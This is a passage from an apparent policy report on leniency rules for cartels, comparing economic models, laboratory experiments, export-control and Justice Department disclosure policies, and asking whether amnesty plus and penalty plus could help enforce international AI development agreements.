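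In a 2009 model, Jesko Herre and Alexander Rasch studied how much the authorities need the leader's information. According to Bos and Wandschneider, the model supports admitting leaders when the chance of conviction is low, because their evidence may then be essential. It supports excluding them when that chance is high, because unequal treatment of members makes the cartel harder to sustain. *Excluding Ringleaders from Leniency Programs*, a 2012 paper Herre and Rasch wrote with Wanda Mimra, models a cartel in which no single firm can prove the case and members can pay each other. Chen and colleagues report that exclusion has little effect in that model when the leader has a lot of evidence, particularly if an investigation is unlikely.

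*Optimal Leniency Programs when Firms Have Cumulative and Asymmetric Evidence* (Blatter, Emons and Sticher, 2014) also assumes that one firm's evidence might not be enough. According to Charistos, the later published version shows that exclusion can help if the firms' evidence is similar in strength. An authority that can build its case from the other members' evidence loses less by excluding the leader.

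When the reward for confessing is larger, a leader gives up more by becoming ineligible, which should discourage it from leading. But exclusion also removes a stronger reason to betray the cartel. *A note on cartel ringleaders and the corporate leniency programme* (2013), Bos and Wandschneider's follow-up to their model, found that exclusion can make the leader more willing to stay in the cartel if the first applicant's discount is high enough. Excluding leaders is therefore most likely to backfire when the first applicant gets full immunity, the largest possible discount on a fine.

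If authorities pay cash rewards for reporting cartels, a company or executive might start one in order to collect the reward. A leader that receives only immunity can't make money from the confession itself. An authority could therefore bar leaders from rewards and still let them apply for immunity.

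## Laboratory experiments on the plus rules and ringleaders

Economists have tested some of these predictions in laboratories by paying people to act as competing firms and watching whether they collude. Unlike court records, an experiment shows every cartel, including those that nobody reports or detects. Researchers can also change one rule while keeping everything else the same.

### How a cartel experiment works

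Each subject, usually a student, sits at a separate computer and runs a firm that competes with one or two others. Over 20 or more rounds the subjects set prices and earn profits, which the researchers convert into cash at the end. Before setting a price, they may agree to talk to their competitors. Talking counts as forming a cartel and exposes them to a fine, but they may be able to report the cartel in return for leniency. Different subjects play under different rules, and the researchers compare how often they collude, what they charge and how often they report.

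*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment with 390 subjects in Stockholm and Rome, who played in pairs. A table listed the profit from every combination of prices between 0 and 12. Each subject earned 100 points a round if both charged 3, the competitive price, and 180 if both charged 9. A subject who charged 7 while the partner charged 9 earned 296, and the partner earned 20. Pairs could agree on a price, but the agreement was not binding.

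An undiscovered cartel had a 10 percent chance of detection each round, and the fine was 200 points. Under ordinary leniency, a subject who reported alone paid nothing, while the partner paid in full. If both reported, each paid half. Subjects had two chances to report, one in secret before they saw each other's prices and one afterwards. After each round, a pair had an 85 percent chance of playing another, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

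Adding leniency to a system of fines cut the rate at which pairs formed cartels from 32 to 18 percent. But the cartels that still formed charged higher prices, averaging 7.0 instead of 6.1. A rule can therefore prevent some cartels and leave the customers of the others worse off, so experiments on leniency have to measure prices as well as the number of cartels.

### Amnesty plus

In *Fighting Multi-Market Cartels*, the comparison of American and European leniency mentioned earlier, Brisset, Cochard and Lambert let subjects collude in two markets. Amnesty plus significantly increased reporting both before and after a first cartel came to light. The results did not confirm that it encourages cartels.

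The rise in early reporting is the more surprising result, given Roux and von Ungern-Sternberg's doubts about first confessions. The subjects may have trusted each other less than the firms in their model do.

The reassuring result about cartel formation holds only under some conditions, and amnesty plus appears riskiest where fines are low. The same three economists later compared fines alone, ordinary leniency and amnesty plus, each with low and high fines. With the low fine, amnesty plus significantly increased collusion in both markets at once, and prices were higher. With the high fine, it led to about as much collusion as the other policies and more reporting than ordinary leniency. It also made cartels less stable when a pair colluded in only one market.

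That warning may apply less to plus rules that give only a partial discount. In the later experiment, reporting the second cartel cancelled the whole fine for the first. The economists chose full cancellation to create the greatest possible contrast with ordinary leniency. Judging by Lefouili and Roux's model, a partial discount, such as Brazil's one third, would probably have encouraged fewer cartels.

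The other feature is that once a subject cheated or reported in either market, the pair could not collude again in either until the researchers assigned new partners. This gave subjects with two cartels a strong reason to stay loyal in both. The restriction resembles how subjects behaved without it in the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues. Pairs there were free to collude again, but under leniency they almost never did after one member had cheated and reported the cartel.

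### Penalty plus

No published experiment appears to test penalty plus. A good test would compare the surcharge alone, the amnesty plus discount alone and both together, since the earlier numerical example suggests the two may work only when combined.

The closest evidence concerns ordinary fines. In extra sessions, Bigoni and colleagues raised the chance of detection from 10 to 20 percent and the fine from 200 to 300 points, tripling the expected fine. This deterred more cartels and lowered average prices when there was no leniency, but did neither when there was. The researchers thought this was probably because most of the increase came from the higher chance of detection, which matters less to subjects who expect someone to report the cartel anyway.

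A separate experiment in Wandschneider's thesis, with 180 students in groups of three, supports that explanation. It compared low fines and frequent detection with high fines and rare detection, keeping the expected fine the same. The two combinations deterred cartels equally well without leniency, but high fines and rare detection deterred significantly more when leniency was available.

Both experiments suggest that when subjects can confess, they respond more to the size of the fine than to the chance that the authorities find the cartel on their own. This mildly supports penalty plus, which raises the fine. But unlike an ordinary fine, which applies to everyone from the start, the surcharge applies only after a first conviction and a decision to stay silent. Nobody has yet observed whether it makes people confess at that point or, as Marx and colleagues predicted, helps them commit to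 silence.

### Ringleaders who press first or propose the price

Bigoni and colleagues also ran a session with a ringleader exclusion. The first of the two subjects to press the button asking for a conversation became the ringleader and could no longer report. They compared 32 students in Rome who played under this rule with 32 others there who played under ordinary leniency.

Subjects tried to form cartels in 29 percent of possible cases when ringleaders were excluded from leniency and in 34 percent when they were not, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with exclusion, average prices were higher (4.8 versus 3.9), and subjects undercut an agreed price less often (23 percent of cases versus 47 percent). Both differences were highly significant.

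There was only one session under each rule, so something peculiar to one group of students could have caused part of the price gap. Location also mattered. Under ordinary leniency the average price in Stockholm was 5.4, and the difference from Rome is larger than the apparent effect of exclusion. Bigoni and colleagues also warned that a two-firm market is the worst possible setting for excluding a ringleader.

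Wandschneider split 114 students into groups of three. Of these students, 51 played under a rule that let everyone report and 63 under a rule that barred the ringleader. In each round, firms set prices between 0 and 100. The firm with the lowest price made the only sale, and firms that tied shared the revenue. A cartel formed only if all three members wanted to talk. The computer then prompted one of them at random to suggest a price, and it kept prompting until the other two accepted a suggestion or two minutes had passed. Whoever made the accepted suggestion was the ringleader. The chance of detection was 20 percent, and each member's fine was 10 percent of the price it had charged.

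Individual subjects were about equally willing to collude under both rules, at 63 percent when everyone could report and 65 percent when the leader could not. But all three members of a group agreed to talk in 27 percent of rounds under the first rule and 36 percent under the second, a significant difference (p < 0.01). Wandschneider suggested that the lower expected fine for the two ordinary members outweighed the higher one for the leader. If so, more individuals should have favoured collusion when the leader was excluded, but hardly any more did. Willing subjects were instead more often in the same group. The gap in group agreement arose mainly in the first ten rounds and was not significant in the last ten.

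Excluding the leader had a much larger effect on reporting. At least one member reported every cartel when everyone was eligible, but only 52 percent of cartels were reported when the leader was barred (p < 0.001). Losing the leader as an informant explains little of this fall. Subjects reported 81 percent of the time when everyone was eligible. If the two ordinary members had kept reporting at that rate, independently of each other, about 96 percent of cartels would still have been reported. Instead, their reporting rate fell to 44 percent.

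This is good evidence that excluding ringleaders weakens the race to confess. Roughly 39 percent of cartels escaped a fine when the leader was barred, compared with none when everyone could report, after allowing for the computer's random detections.

However, customers did not pay more. Cartels sold at an average price of 58 with exclusion and 65 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. At least one member undercut the agreed price in 63 percent of cartels with exclusion and 52 percent without it (p = 0.09).

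### Ringleaders who volunteer or have no choice

Clemens and Rau (2019), in *Do discriminatory leniency policies fight hard‐core cartels?*, let subjects decide whether to lead. The 156 subjects played in groups of three, with a 15 percent chance of detection. Anyone who opened a chat with the others to start a cartel became a ringleader. One version of the exclusion allowed at most two ringleaders in a group, and another allowed all three members to become ringleaders.

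| Leniency rule | Rate of cartel formation |
|---|---|
| No leniency | 82% |
| Everyone eligible | 63% |
| Ringleaders excluded, at most two per group | 80% |
| Ringleaders excluded, no limit on their number | 86% |

Excluding ringleaders eliminated nearly all the benefit of having a leniency programme. More subjects became ringleaders when the role made them ineligible for leniency, although such a rule is meant to have the opposite effect. Their messages suggest that giving up leniency had become a way to prove loyalty. One subject worried that a partner who never opened the chat might report the others, and another wrote that trust would grow if that partner opened it too.

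If all three members volunteer, nobody can receive leniency, as if there were no programme. That would explain why the 86 percent rate is so close to the rate with no leniency. The difference between 80 and 86 percent is small and may be due to chance. Subjects in this experiment rarely reported a cartel under any rule, so leniency probably deterred them more through fear of being reported than through actual reports.

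*The Effects of Ringleader Discrimination on Cartel Stability and Deterrence* (Hesch, 2012) tested the effect of excluding ringleaders from leniency. According to Wandschneider's account of the design, the computer picked a leader at random from a group of three in each round, and the chance of detection was either 15 or 75 percent. At 15 percent, the exclusion made cartels easier to form and more stable, and prices were significantly higher.

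Hesch reports the opposite at 75 percent, but also that the results were in line with those when everyone could apply for leniency. These results suggest that exclusion stopped doing harm, but they don't show that it deterred cartels better than equal treatment. This fits Herre and Rasch's prediction that excluding leaders makes more sense when a conviction is likely anyway. Real cartel detection rates are probably much closer to 15 percent, since Wandschneider cites an older estimate of 13 to 17 percent.

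### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Group size | Who becomes a ringleader | Effect of excluding ringleaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigoni and colleagues | 2 | The first to ask for a conversation | No significant change in attempts to collude, higher prices |
| Wandschneider | 3 | The member whose price suggestion the others accept | More cartels, less reporting, no significant change in prices |
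| Clemens and Rau | 3 | Anyone who opens the chat | More cartels and more ringleaders |
| Hesch | 3 | A member picked at random | More cartels and higher prices, but only when detection is unlikely |

None of the four experiments found that excluding ringleaders significantly reduced collusion at a realistic chance of detection, but some were better designed to show such an effect than others. The rule is supposed to make people reluctant to lead, which it can do only if they are able to avoid leading. Hesch's subjects could avoid leading only by staying out of the cartel.

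Wandschneider's subjects had slightly more control over who became ringleader, since they could avoid the role by suggesting a price the others would reject. But more than 70 percent of his cartels agreed on the obvious price of 100, so the role probably usually went to whoever the computer happened to prompt first. For subjects deciding whether to join, exclusion was mainly a one-in-three risk of losing their leniency.

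The other two experiments are better tests of reluctance to lead. A subject in Rome could wait for the partner to press the button first, yet the number of attempts hardly fell. Clemens and Rau's subjects could leave the chat to someone else, but they volunteered more often. It probably matters that several members could lead. A single leader gives up leniency while the others keep theirs, but when everyone can lead, a member who holds back looks like a potential informer.

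The experiments also give conflicting results on whether exclusion makes cartel members more loyal. In Rome, subjects could secretly report the cartel before their partners saw their prices. Across both cities, subjects who undercut a partner under ordinary leniency also reported the cartel about 70 percent of the time, which protected them from the fine. An excluded leader loses this benefit, which Harrington calls the "Deviator Amnesty Effect".

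In Wandschneider's experiment, subjects could report only after seeing everyone's prices, so they could use a report to punish a member who undercut the agreed price. He thought excluding the ringleader from leniency might have increased undercutting because the leader could no longer punish it. This is doubtful, because undercutting an agreed price of 100 by one point raised a subject's revenue from 33 to 99 points, while the fine could not exceed 10. The third member could also usually still report the cheat. The increase was only marginally significant, so it may have been due to chance.

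The low fines in that experiment also limit what it can show about deterrence. If all three members charged 100 and kept to the agreement, each earned 33 points and could lose at most 10, so collusion would have paid even with a fine in every round. When all three reported, each still paid two-thirds of the fine, so barring the leader from reporting cost that subject only about 3 points, or 12 pence. Bigoni and colleagues set a much heavier fine, two and a half times what a successful cartel added to a member's profit each round.

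The rules in these experiments are closest to the European Commission's 1996 notice, which excluded instigators. None of the experiments reproduces the current American rule, which would not exclude a company just for being the first to ask for a conversation. Under the American rule, a second leader would allow both leaders to seek leniency, whereas in Clemens and Rau's experiment each extra volunteer lowered the risk that someone would inform on the group.

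The experiments in Rome and in Wandschneider's thesis also gave the leader no option to report. Since a real leader can still earn a partial discount by confessing, both experiments probably exaggerate how much trust the exclusion creates.

### Rewards for members who report

The experiment by Bigoni and colleagues did not combine the two rules, but it bears on whether ringleaders should be able to collect cash rewards. In one treatment, a subject who reported alone received the partner's 200-point fine. Attempts to form a cartel rose from 38 percent under ordinary leniency to 48 percent, because many subjects formed cartels to undercut and report their partners. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round they formed them, and average prices fell from 4.8 to 4.0. No pair appears to have taken turns collecting the reward.

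The result supports the worry that people will start cartels to collect a reward, but those cartels collapsed almost immediately. Barring leaders from rewards would remove that incentive, but it might also remove some of the distrust that kept prices low.

### From students to companies and states

The stakes in these experiments were small. The 200-point fine in the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues was worth one euro, and subjects received about €25 on average. Wandschneider's largest possible fine was 35 pence. Even so, the subjects who protected themselves with secret reports clearly understood the incentives, and there is no obvious reason why a company's lawyers would miss them. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that a mechanism exists, such as members reporting less when the leader can't report. But they are poor evidence of how strong it is, and an authority can't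 use them to decide how large a discount or surcharge to set.

Some behaviour may also depend on the stakes being low. When fines applied without leniency, subjects whose partners had cheated them reported the cartel in 29 percent of cases, even though doing so cost them the full fine of one euro. A company facing a fine of $100 million would probably think harder before taking revenge, and its executives would have to explain the decision to shareholders.

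Each student in the laboratory also acted as a whole firm, with no executives or subordinates who might confess separately, and none of the experiments included prison or victims' claims for damages. The subjects knew the exact chance of detection and could learn from dozens of rounds in an afternoon, while an executive may take part in only one cartel in a career and has to guess the risk. Students in Stockholm and Rome responded very differently to the same rule, which is another reason not to apply the exact figures to companies.

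States resemble these subjects even less. The experimenters' software deducted every fine automatically, but a government can dispute a finding, refuse to pay or leave the agreement. It may also breach the agreement for security reasons that no fine can offset. The subjects never learned who their partners were, so they had little basis for trust until a rule such as ringleader exclusion provided one. Governments know each other and expect to deal with each other for decades. If two governments already trust each other to keep a secret, barring one from leniency would add little to that trust. Rivals may not believe each other's promises of silence under any rule.

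## Similar rules in export control and corporate crime

American law also rewards companies that confess to violations outside antitrust, even when they have no co-conspirator to beat to the authorities. The closest example to an AI agreement is export controls, which limit who can buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Under one of its rules, a company generally needs a BIS licence to supply controlled items to any foreign organisation on the Entity List.

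For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction or about $365,000 (the 2024 figure), whichever is higher. It can also bar the offender from exporting, or refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution, so one shipment can lead to both civil and criminal penalties.

### What silence costs an exporter

Before April 2023, a company that disclosed its own violation could expect a lower penalty, and a company that stayed silent lost only that credit, according to Dechert's *A New Risk Calculus* (2023). That month Matthew Axelrod, the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, announced in a memorandum that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which can raise the penalty.

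The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the change into its regulations in September 2024 through *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions*. It was still in force in late August 2026, as Factor D of the penalty guidelines in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*. The factor applies when a firm uncovers a significant violation of its own and chooses not to report it. A violation is significant if it involves at least one of the guidelines' aggravating factors, such as recklessness or harm to national security. BIS reasoned that failing to report a violation can add to the harm, because the government can't limit the damage from a shipment it doesn't know about.

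This is the nearest equivalent to penalty plus, but it applies to a company's first known violation as well as to later ones. Like Hammond's version of penalty plus, it could give a company a reason not to look for violations. The guidelines partly deal with that problem, because BIS also responds more severely if managers had reason to know about the violation or arranged the business so that they wouldn't find out.

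BIS doesn't publish the size of the increase, and no aggravating factor can take a penalty above the statutory maximum. But the 2024 rule gave BIS more discretion below that maximum. Under the old guidelines, a company that disclosed a $100 million violation could pay no more than $125,000 if BIS considered the case non-egregious. BIS removed such caps because it thought the penalties were too low to deter violations. Companies that break the rules now risk larger penalties, and even those that come forward can pay far more than before. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending legislation could increase fines further.

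### Credit for reporting another company

Under Axelrod's memorandum, a company could also earn credit by reporting somebody else's violation. According to Akin Gump's *New BIS Enforcement Policy Further Encourages Disclosures and Whistleblowers*, the credit can reduce a penalty in a later case, even one unrelated to the tip. Amnesty plus, by contrast, rewards a company only for confessing to its own offences.

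The credit for tips is less firmly established than the penalty for silence. *A Carrot and a Stick* (Pereira, Jeydel and colleagues, 2023) described the credit as a change of policy, while Crowell & Moring's *New U.S. Department of Commerce Policy Further Incentivizes Disclosures* (2023) presented it as a reminder of something BIS could already do. When BIS summarised the memorandum's policy changes in the 2024 rule, it listed the treatment of silence but not the credit. The rule also removed every published percentage for reductions, so a company can't calculate how much a tip would lower its penalty.

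Even so, the idea suits export controls better than it would suit a cartel. A chip supplier that obeys the rules loses sales to one that doesn't, so it has a commercial reason to report the violator. In a cartel, the competitors best placed to notice the offence are usually taking part in it.

Officials reported that both kinds of disclosure increased. According to Axelrod's figures in JD Supra's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations*, BIS received 80 percent more disclosures of serious violations in fiscal 2023 than in the previous year, and 33 percent more reports about third parties. WTTL's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified* reports smaller increases between the twelve months before BIS announced its new policies and the twelve months after. Significant disclosures rose by nearly 30 percent, and industry tips that produced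 usable leads rose by nearly 20 percent.

These percentages come without the underlying counts, and the penalty for not disclosing violations was in force for less than half of fiscal 2023, which began in October 2022. The United States had also greatly expanded its export controls on Russia and on chips for China during 2022, so companies had more rules to break and more violations to disclose.

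### Three settlements from 2026

The three recent cases below give some idea of what disclosure is worth, although none involved AI chips. The Shanghai affiliate of Exyte, a German engineering company, arranged for local suppliers to deliver flowmeters, pressure transmitters and other parts to a Beijing plant of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. Exyte investigated, disclosed the deliveries and paid $1.5 million, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* (2026).

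Bosch, the German engineering group, disclosed that two subsidiaries had sold sensors and software to Huawei without a licence between 2020 and 2024. Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security fined the company $36.2 million. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, and Bosch gave up $11.4 million in profits, part of which counted towards the fine.

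Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment that had shipped machines to SMIC through South Korea, received the largest of the three penalties. It paid $252.5 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

| Company | Value of the goods | Civil penalty | Share of the statutory maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 26% |
| Bosch | About $72 million | $36.2 million | 25% |
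| Applied Materials | About $126 million | $252.5 million | 100% |

The two companies known to have disclosed each paid about a quarter of the maximum. Applied Materials is a poor comparison because its conduct was more serious in other ways. It shipped chipmaking machines after BIS had warned it by letter that certain sales to SMIC required a licence. Its case does show that an extra penalty for silence has a limit, because a company already facing the maximum can't pay more for hiding the violation.

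Companies also get less in return for disclosing violations to BIS than for seeking leniency from the Antitrust Division. BIS charged Exyte after the company came forward, even though its parts were in the least restricted category of controlled goods and outside distributors had delivered them.

### The Justice Department's three tiers

The criminal side of a case like Bosch's falls under the Justice Department's corporate enforcement policy of March 2026, which does not cover antitrust. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces the policy to a foreign bribery programme that the Department's Criminal Division started in 2016. Until 2025 the Criminal Division offered companies only a presumption that it would not prosecute. Since then it has promised not to prosecute companies that meet its conditions.

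Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) sets out the three tiers. The last column below assumes the fine range starts at $160 million, as in XYZ's case.

| Tier | Which companies it covers | What they receive | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I | Those that disclose voluntarily, cooperate fully and put things right, with no aggravating circumstances | No prosecution, but they give up their profits from the crime | $0 |
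| Part II | Those that miss Part I only because their good-faith disclosure did not qualify or because of aggravating circumstances | A non-prosecution agreement of under three years, with 50 to 75 percent off the bottom of the range | $40 million to $80 million |
| Part III | All others, including those with particularly egregious or multiple aggravating circumstances | Whatever prosecutors think appropriate, with at most 50 percent off | $80 million or more |

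Under a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors do not bring charges as long as the company keeps its promises. Ifrah Law's *The New Corporate Enforcement Blueprint* says that a Part III company that cooperates fully can normally expect its discount to be taken off the bottom of the range.

Aggravating circumstances include the seriousness of the offence, how widely it spread through the company and earlier convictions. Prosecutors can still decline to prosecute after weighing these against the company's disclosure, cooperation and remediation. They would probably treat a company's role in organising a crime as part of the offence's seriousness. That could move the company from Part I to Part II, but it would still have a good reason to confess.

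### Reducing leniency instead of refusing it

An antitrust ringleader with the same fine range would do worse. If it earned a discount like KYB's 40 percent, it would plead guilty and pay $96 million, whereas under Part II it would pay at most $80 million and avoid a conviction.

General Cable, an American cable maker, received this kind of reduced leniency under the 2016 programme. It disclosed illegal payments in at least five countries, but prosecutors would not let it off entirely because senior executives had knowingly failed to put proper controls on those payments. It received a non-prosecution agreement and a $20 million penalty, 50 percent below the bottom of the penalty range. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, cooperated in its own bribery case that year but had not disclosed the conduct or fully remedied it, and received a 20 percent reduction. If executives' involvement had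 barred General Cable from any credit for disclosure, the company would have had much less reason to come forward.

Graduated treatment is harder to predict than a bar. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) calls the policy's definition of aggravating factors "relatively malleable" and asks whether different parts of the Department will apply it differently. A company that can't tell whether it will fall under Part I or Part II may hesitate to come forward, for the reasons Hammond gave about antitrust leniency. However, the policy tells prosecutors to inform companies about their eligibility as soon as practicable, and Part II limits how bad the outcome can be for a company that qualifies.

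There is little evidence yet on how well the tiers work. The Bosch decision in June 2026 was only the second declination anywhere in the Department under the new policy, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). These two cases do not show how many companies chose not to report violations.

The policy also protects fewer people than antitrust leniency. Type A leniency covers cooperating executives, while the Department of Justice presented the 2026 policy as a way to pursue culpable individuals more quickly. If senior managers organised the offence, they may also decide whether the company confesses, and a confession could protect the company but send them to prison.

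### How the regimes compare

| | Antitrust | Export control (civil penalties) | 2026 corporate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may confess | The first cartel member to qualify, unless it was a ringleader | Any violator | Any company, with less leniency if there are aggravating circumstances |
| To what | A cartel, and under amnesty plus a second one | Its own violations, with credit also for reporting others | Its own crimes |
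| What it gains | Immunity, and under amnesty plus a discount on the first fine | A lower penalty, and sometimes none | No prosecution, or a reduced fine |
| What silence costs | The chance of immunity, and under penalty plus a heavier sentence for the second cartel | The credit, and a heavier penalty even for a first violation | The chance of a declination, and any discount above 50 percent |

The 2026 policy differs most from amnesty plus in how it treats a company that prosecutors have already caught once. It counts a criminal conviction or settlement in the past five years as an aggravating circumstance, and also counts an older one if it was for similar misconduct. If XYZ's two offences fell under this policy and it reported the second soon after settling the first, it might pay $40 million to $80 million for the second instead of nothing.

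The Department has struggled to settle how to treat repeat offenders. Andrews and colleagues note that repeat offenders could once receive no more than 25 percent off, which may have discouraged them from disclosing. The Criminal Division narrowed its definition of a repeat offender in 2025, and the Department widened it again in 2026. Punishing a company more because of its record is sensible, but it reduces the reward for confessing in a situation where amnesty plus would increase that reward.

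### Confessing without a partner

A lone violator has to weigh the cost of confessing against the chance of being caught. Suppose a company made $50 million from a crime and faces the same $160 million minimum fine. If it discloses and qualifies for Part I, it gives up the $50 million. If it stays silent and is caught, it can still cooperate. Andrews and colleagues report discounts of 45 percent for AAR, an aviation company, and Albemarle, a chemical maker, although neither received credit for a voluntary and timely disclosure. With that discount, the company would pay an $88 million fine and also give up the $50 million, for a total of $138 million.

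Disclosure is then cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above 36 percent. Without the discount for late cooperation, the threshold would be 24 percent. Discounts for companies that cooperate after discovery help the Department finish cases, but they also make silence safer. The example leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and private lawsuits, all of which Andrews and colleagues count among the costs of coming forward.

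Having an accomplice can change whether a violator confesses. If officials have a 15 percent chance of finding the crime, a lone violator will stay silent. If an accomplice has an independent 30 percent chance of reporting it, the total chance of exposure rises to about 40 percent, which is enough to make confession worthwhile. The 2026 policy has no formal "first applicant only" rule, but accomplices can still race to confess under it, because a disclosure counts as voluntary only if it comes before an imminent threat of discovery.

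When a violator has no accomplice who might report first, the pressure to self-report must come from another source. An extra penalty for silence adds little when discovery is unlikely, which is also why penalty plus was weak on its own in the earlier example. Competitors' tips and the authorities' own investigations can make discovery more likely.

Employees can also prompt a company to disclose misconduct. Under the 2026 policy, a company that receives an internal whistleblower report must disclose as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 120 days at the latest, to keep its chance of a declination. A lone violator faces this deadline only if someone inside the company objects and is willing to complain to management.

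## Would the two plus rules work in AI agreements?

Amnesty plus and penalty plus could help an enforcing body learn about minor or failed breaches by AI developers. They are unlikely to expose a secret training run that produced a valuable model, and penalty plus is a particularly poor fit for states. These conclusions are extrapolated from antitrust, because the United States and China, which any serious AI agreement would need, have not announced limits that anyone could breach.

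### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the talks would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open or which incidents would justify using it. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

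Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor whether this happens.

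By late November 2026, the two governments had announced a warning channel and further talks, but no limit on AI development and no penalty for exceeding one. They may not go much further soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In the same article, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. An agency that received those reports could later also take confessions.

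### What the proposals say about violations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, has drafted a full agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a facility declared by its government. Governments would update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days.

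Under the draft, a government that discovers a run above the limits must halt it and report it to the agreement's technical body. But a duty to report gives someone who broke the rules on purpose little incentive to come forward, and leniency is meant to provide that incentive.

The draft penalizes companies and states differently. Each government would have an agency that punishes companies and researchers for restricted research, with penalties proportionate to the violation and large enough to deter. The other members would use diplomacy and economic sanctions against a state that breaks the agreement, and could go as far as disrupting a dangerous project. The draft also offers whistleblowers protection and incentives.

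Other proposals focus on detection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for monitoring technology that isn't ready yet. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) identifies ten methods and separates those that need a country's permission from those that don't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also assesses how often each method would raise a false alarm, which matters for any rule that increases penalties. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, address a different problem by applying leniency to AI agents that collude with each other.

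### Five conditions

The antitrust evidence suggests that the plus rules need five conditions to work. Developers governed by domestic law could meet most of them, but states would struggle to meet at least two.

| What the plus rules need | A developer under domestic law | A state |
|---|---|---|
| One party with several separable violations | Likely | Likely |
| A body that sets penalties and can reduce them | Yes, if the law creates one | Doubtful, above all for the United States and China |
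| A real threat of detection | Strong for huge data centres, weaker for small ones | Similar, but a state can obstruct inspectors |
| A confession that gives inspectors new evidence | Yes | Yes |
| A secret worth less than the penalty avoided | For minor or failed breaches | Seldom |

A large developer could easily commit several violations. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, these might include keeping an undeclared cluster, starting a training run without approval and carrying out restricted research. But the plus rules help only if finding one violation doesn't expose the others. If a developer used its undeclared data centre for a prohibited run, inspectors who found the data centre would ask what the chips had been used for, and the developer might have little left to confess. The rules could still help with a run on a partner's chips in another country, which would be as separate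 from the data centre as sprockets were from widgets.

A legislature can give a domestic agency the power to fine developers and publish discounts, but an international body has such powers over states only if its members grant them. In the draft, the United States and China are the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Neither would vote for a penalty against itself, and a state that can block the whole penalty gains nothing from a discount. Other members could still impose sanctions, but a state promised a reduction would have to rely on each of those governments to keep the promise.

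Whether a data centre is detected depends heavily on its size. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s, or equivalent, are hard to hide because of their buildings and power use. A prohibited run needs far fewer chips. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so 1,600 could perform 10²⁴ in the same time, or perhaps two weeks at realistic efficiency. At the 2025 prices in the draft, those 1,600 chips would cost about $50 million. A developer could finish the run between two updates of its government's register, and inspectors who arrived later would have to reconstruct it from whatever records remained.

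A confession is more valuable when inspectors can't easily get the same information themselves. They can count chips and measure electricity, but the developer knows what it trained, which methods it used and who has copies. A partner's role may be even harder to discover from outside, particularly if the partner only supplied computing power.

Whether the developer would confess depends on how much the secret is worth to it.

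### A hidden training run

Suppose inspectors find a developer's undeclared data centre. They don't know that the developer also carried out a prohibited training run with a partner, on the partner's chips in another country. As in the earlier price-fixing example, the penalties are $100 million for the data centre and $80 million for the run. If the developer confesses to the run, it gets 20 percent off the data centre penalty. If it stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that inspectors find out about the run and add a 50 percent surcharge to the penalty for it.

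As before, confessing saves $32 million. That was just enough to make the price fixer give up a second cartel worth $30 million, but the developer stays silent if keeping the run secret is worth $300 million to it. Even forgiving the whole penalty for the data centre would raise the saving to only $112 million.

| Terms | Saving from confessing | Chance of discovery above which the developer confesses |
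|---|---|---|
| No plus rules | $8 million | 81% |
| 20 percent discount and 50 percent surcharge | $32 million | 69% |
| Whole first penalty forgiven, and 50 percent surcharge | $112 million | 51% |

The last column assumes that the developer loses the model if inspectors discover the run. If it could keep using the model after discovery, it wouldn't confess even if discovery were certain. Confessing would save it $140 million with the 20 percent discount and $220 million with full forgiveness, while the model would be worth about $333 million.

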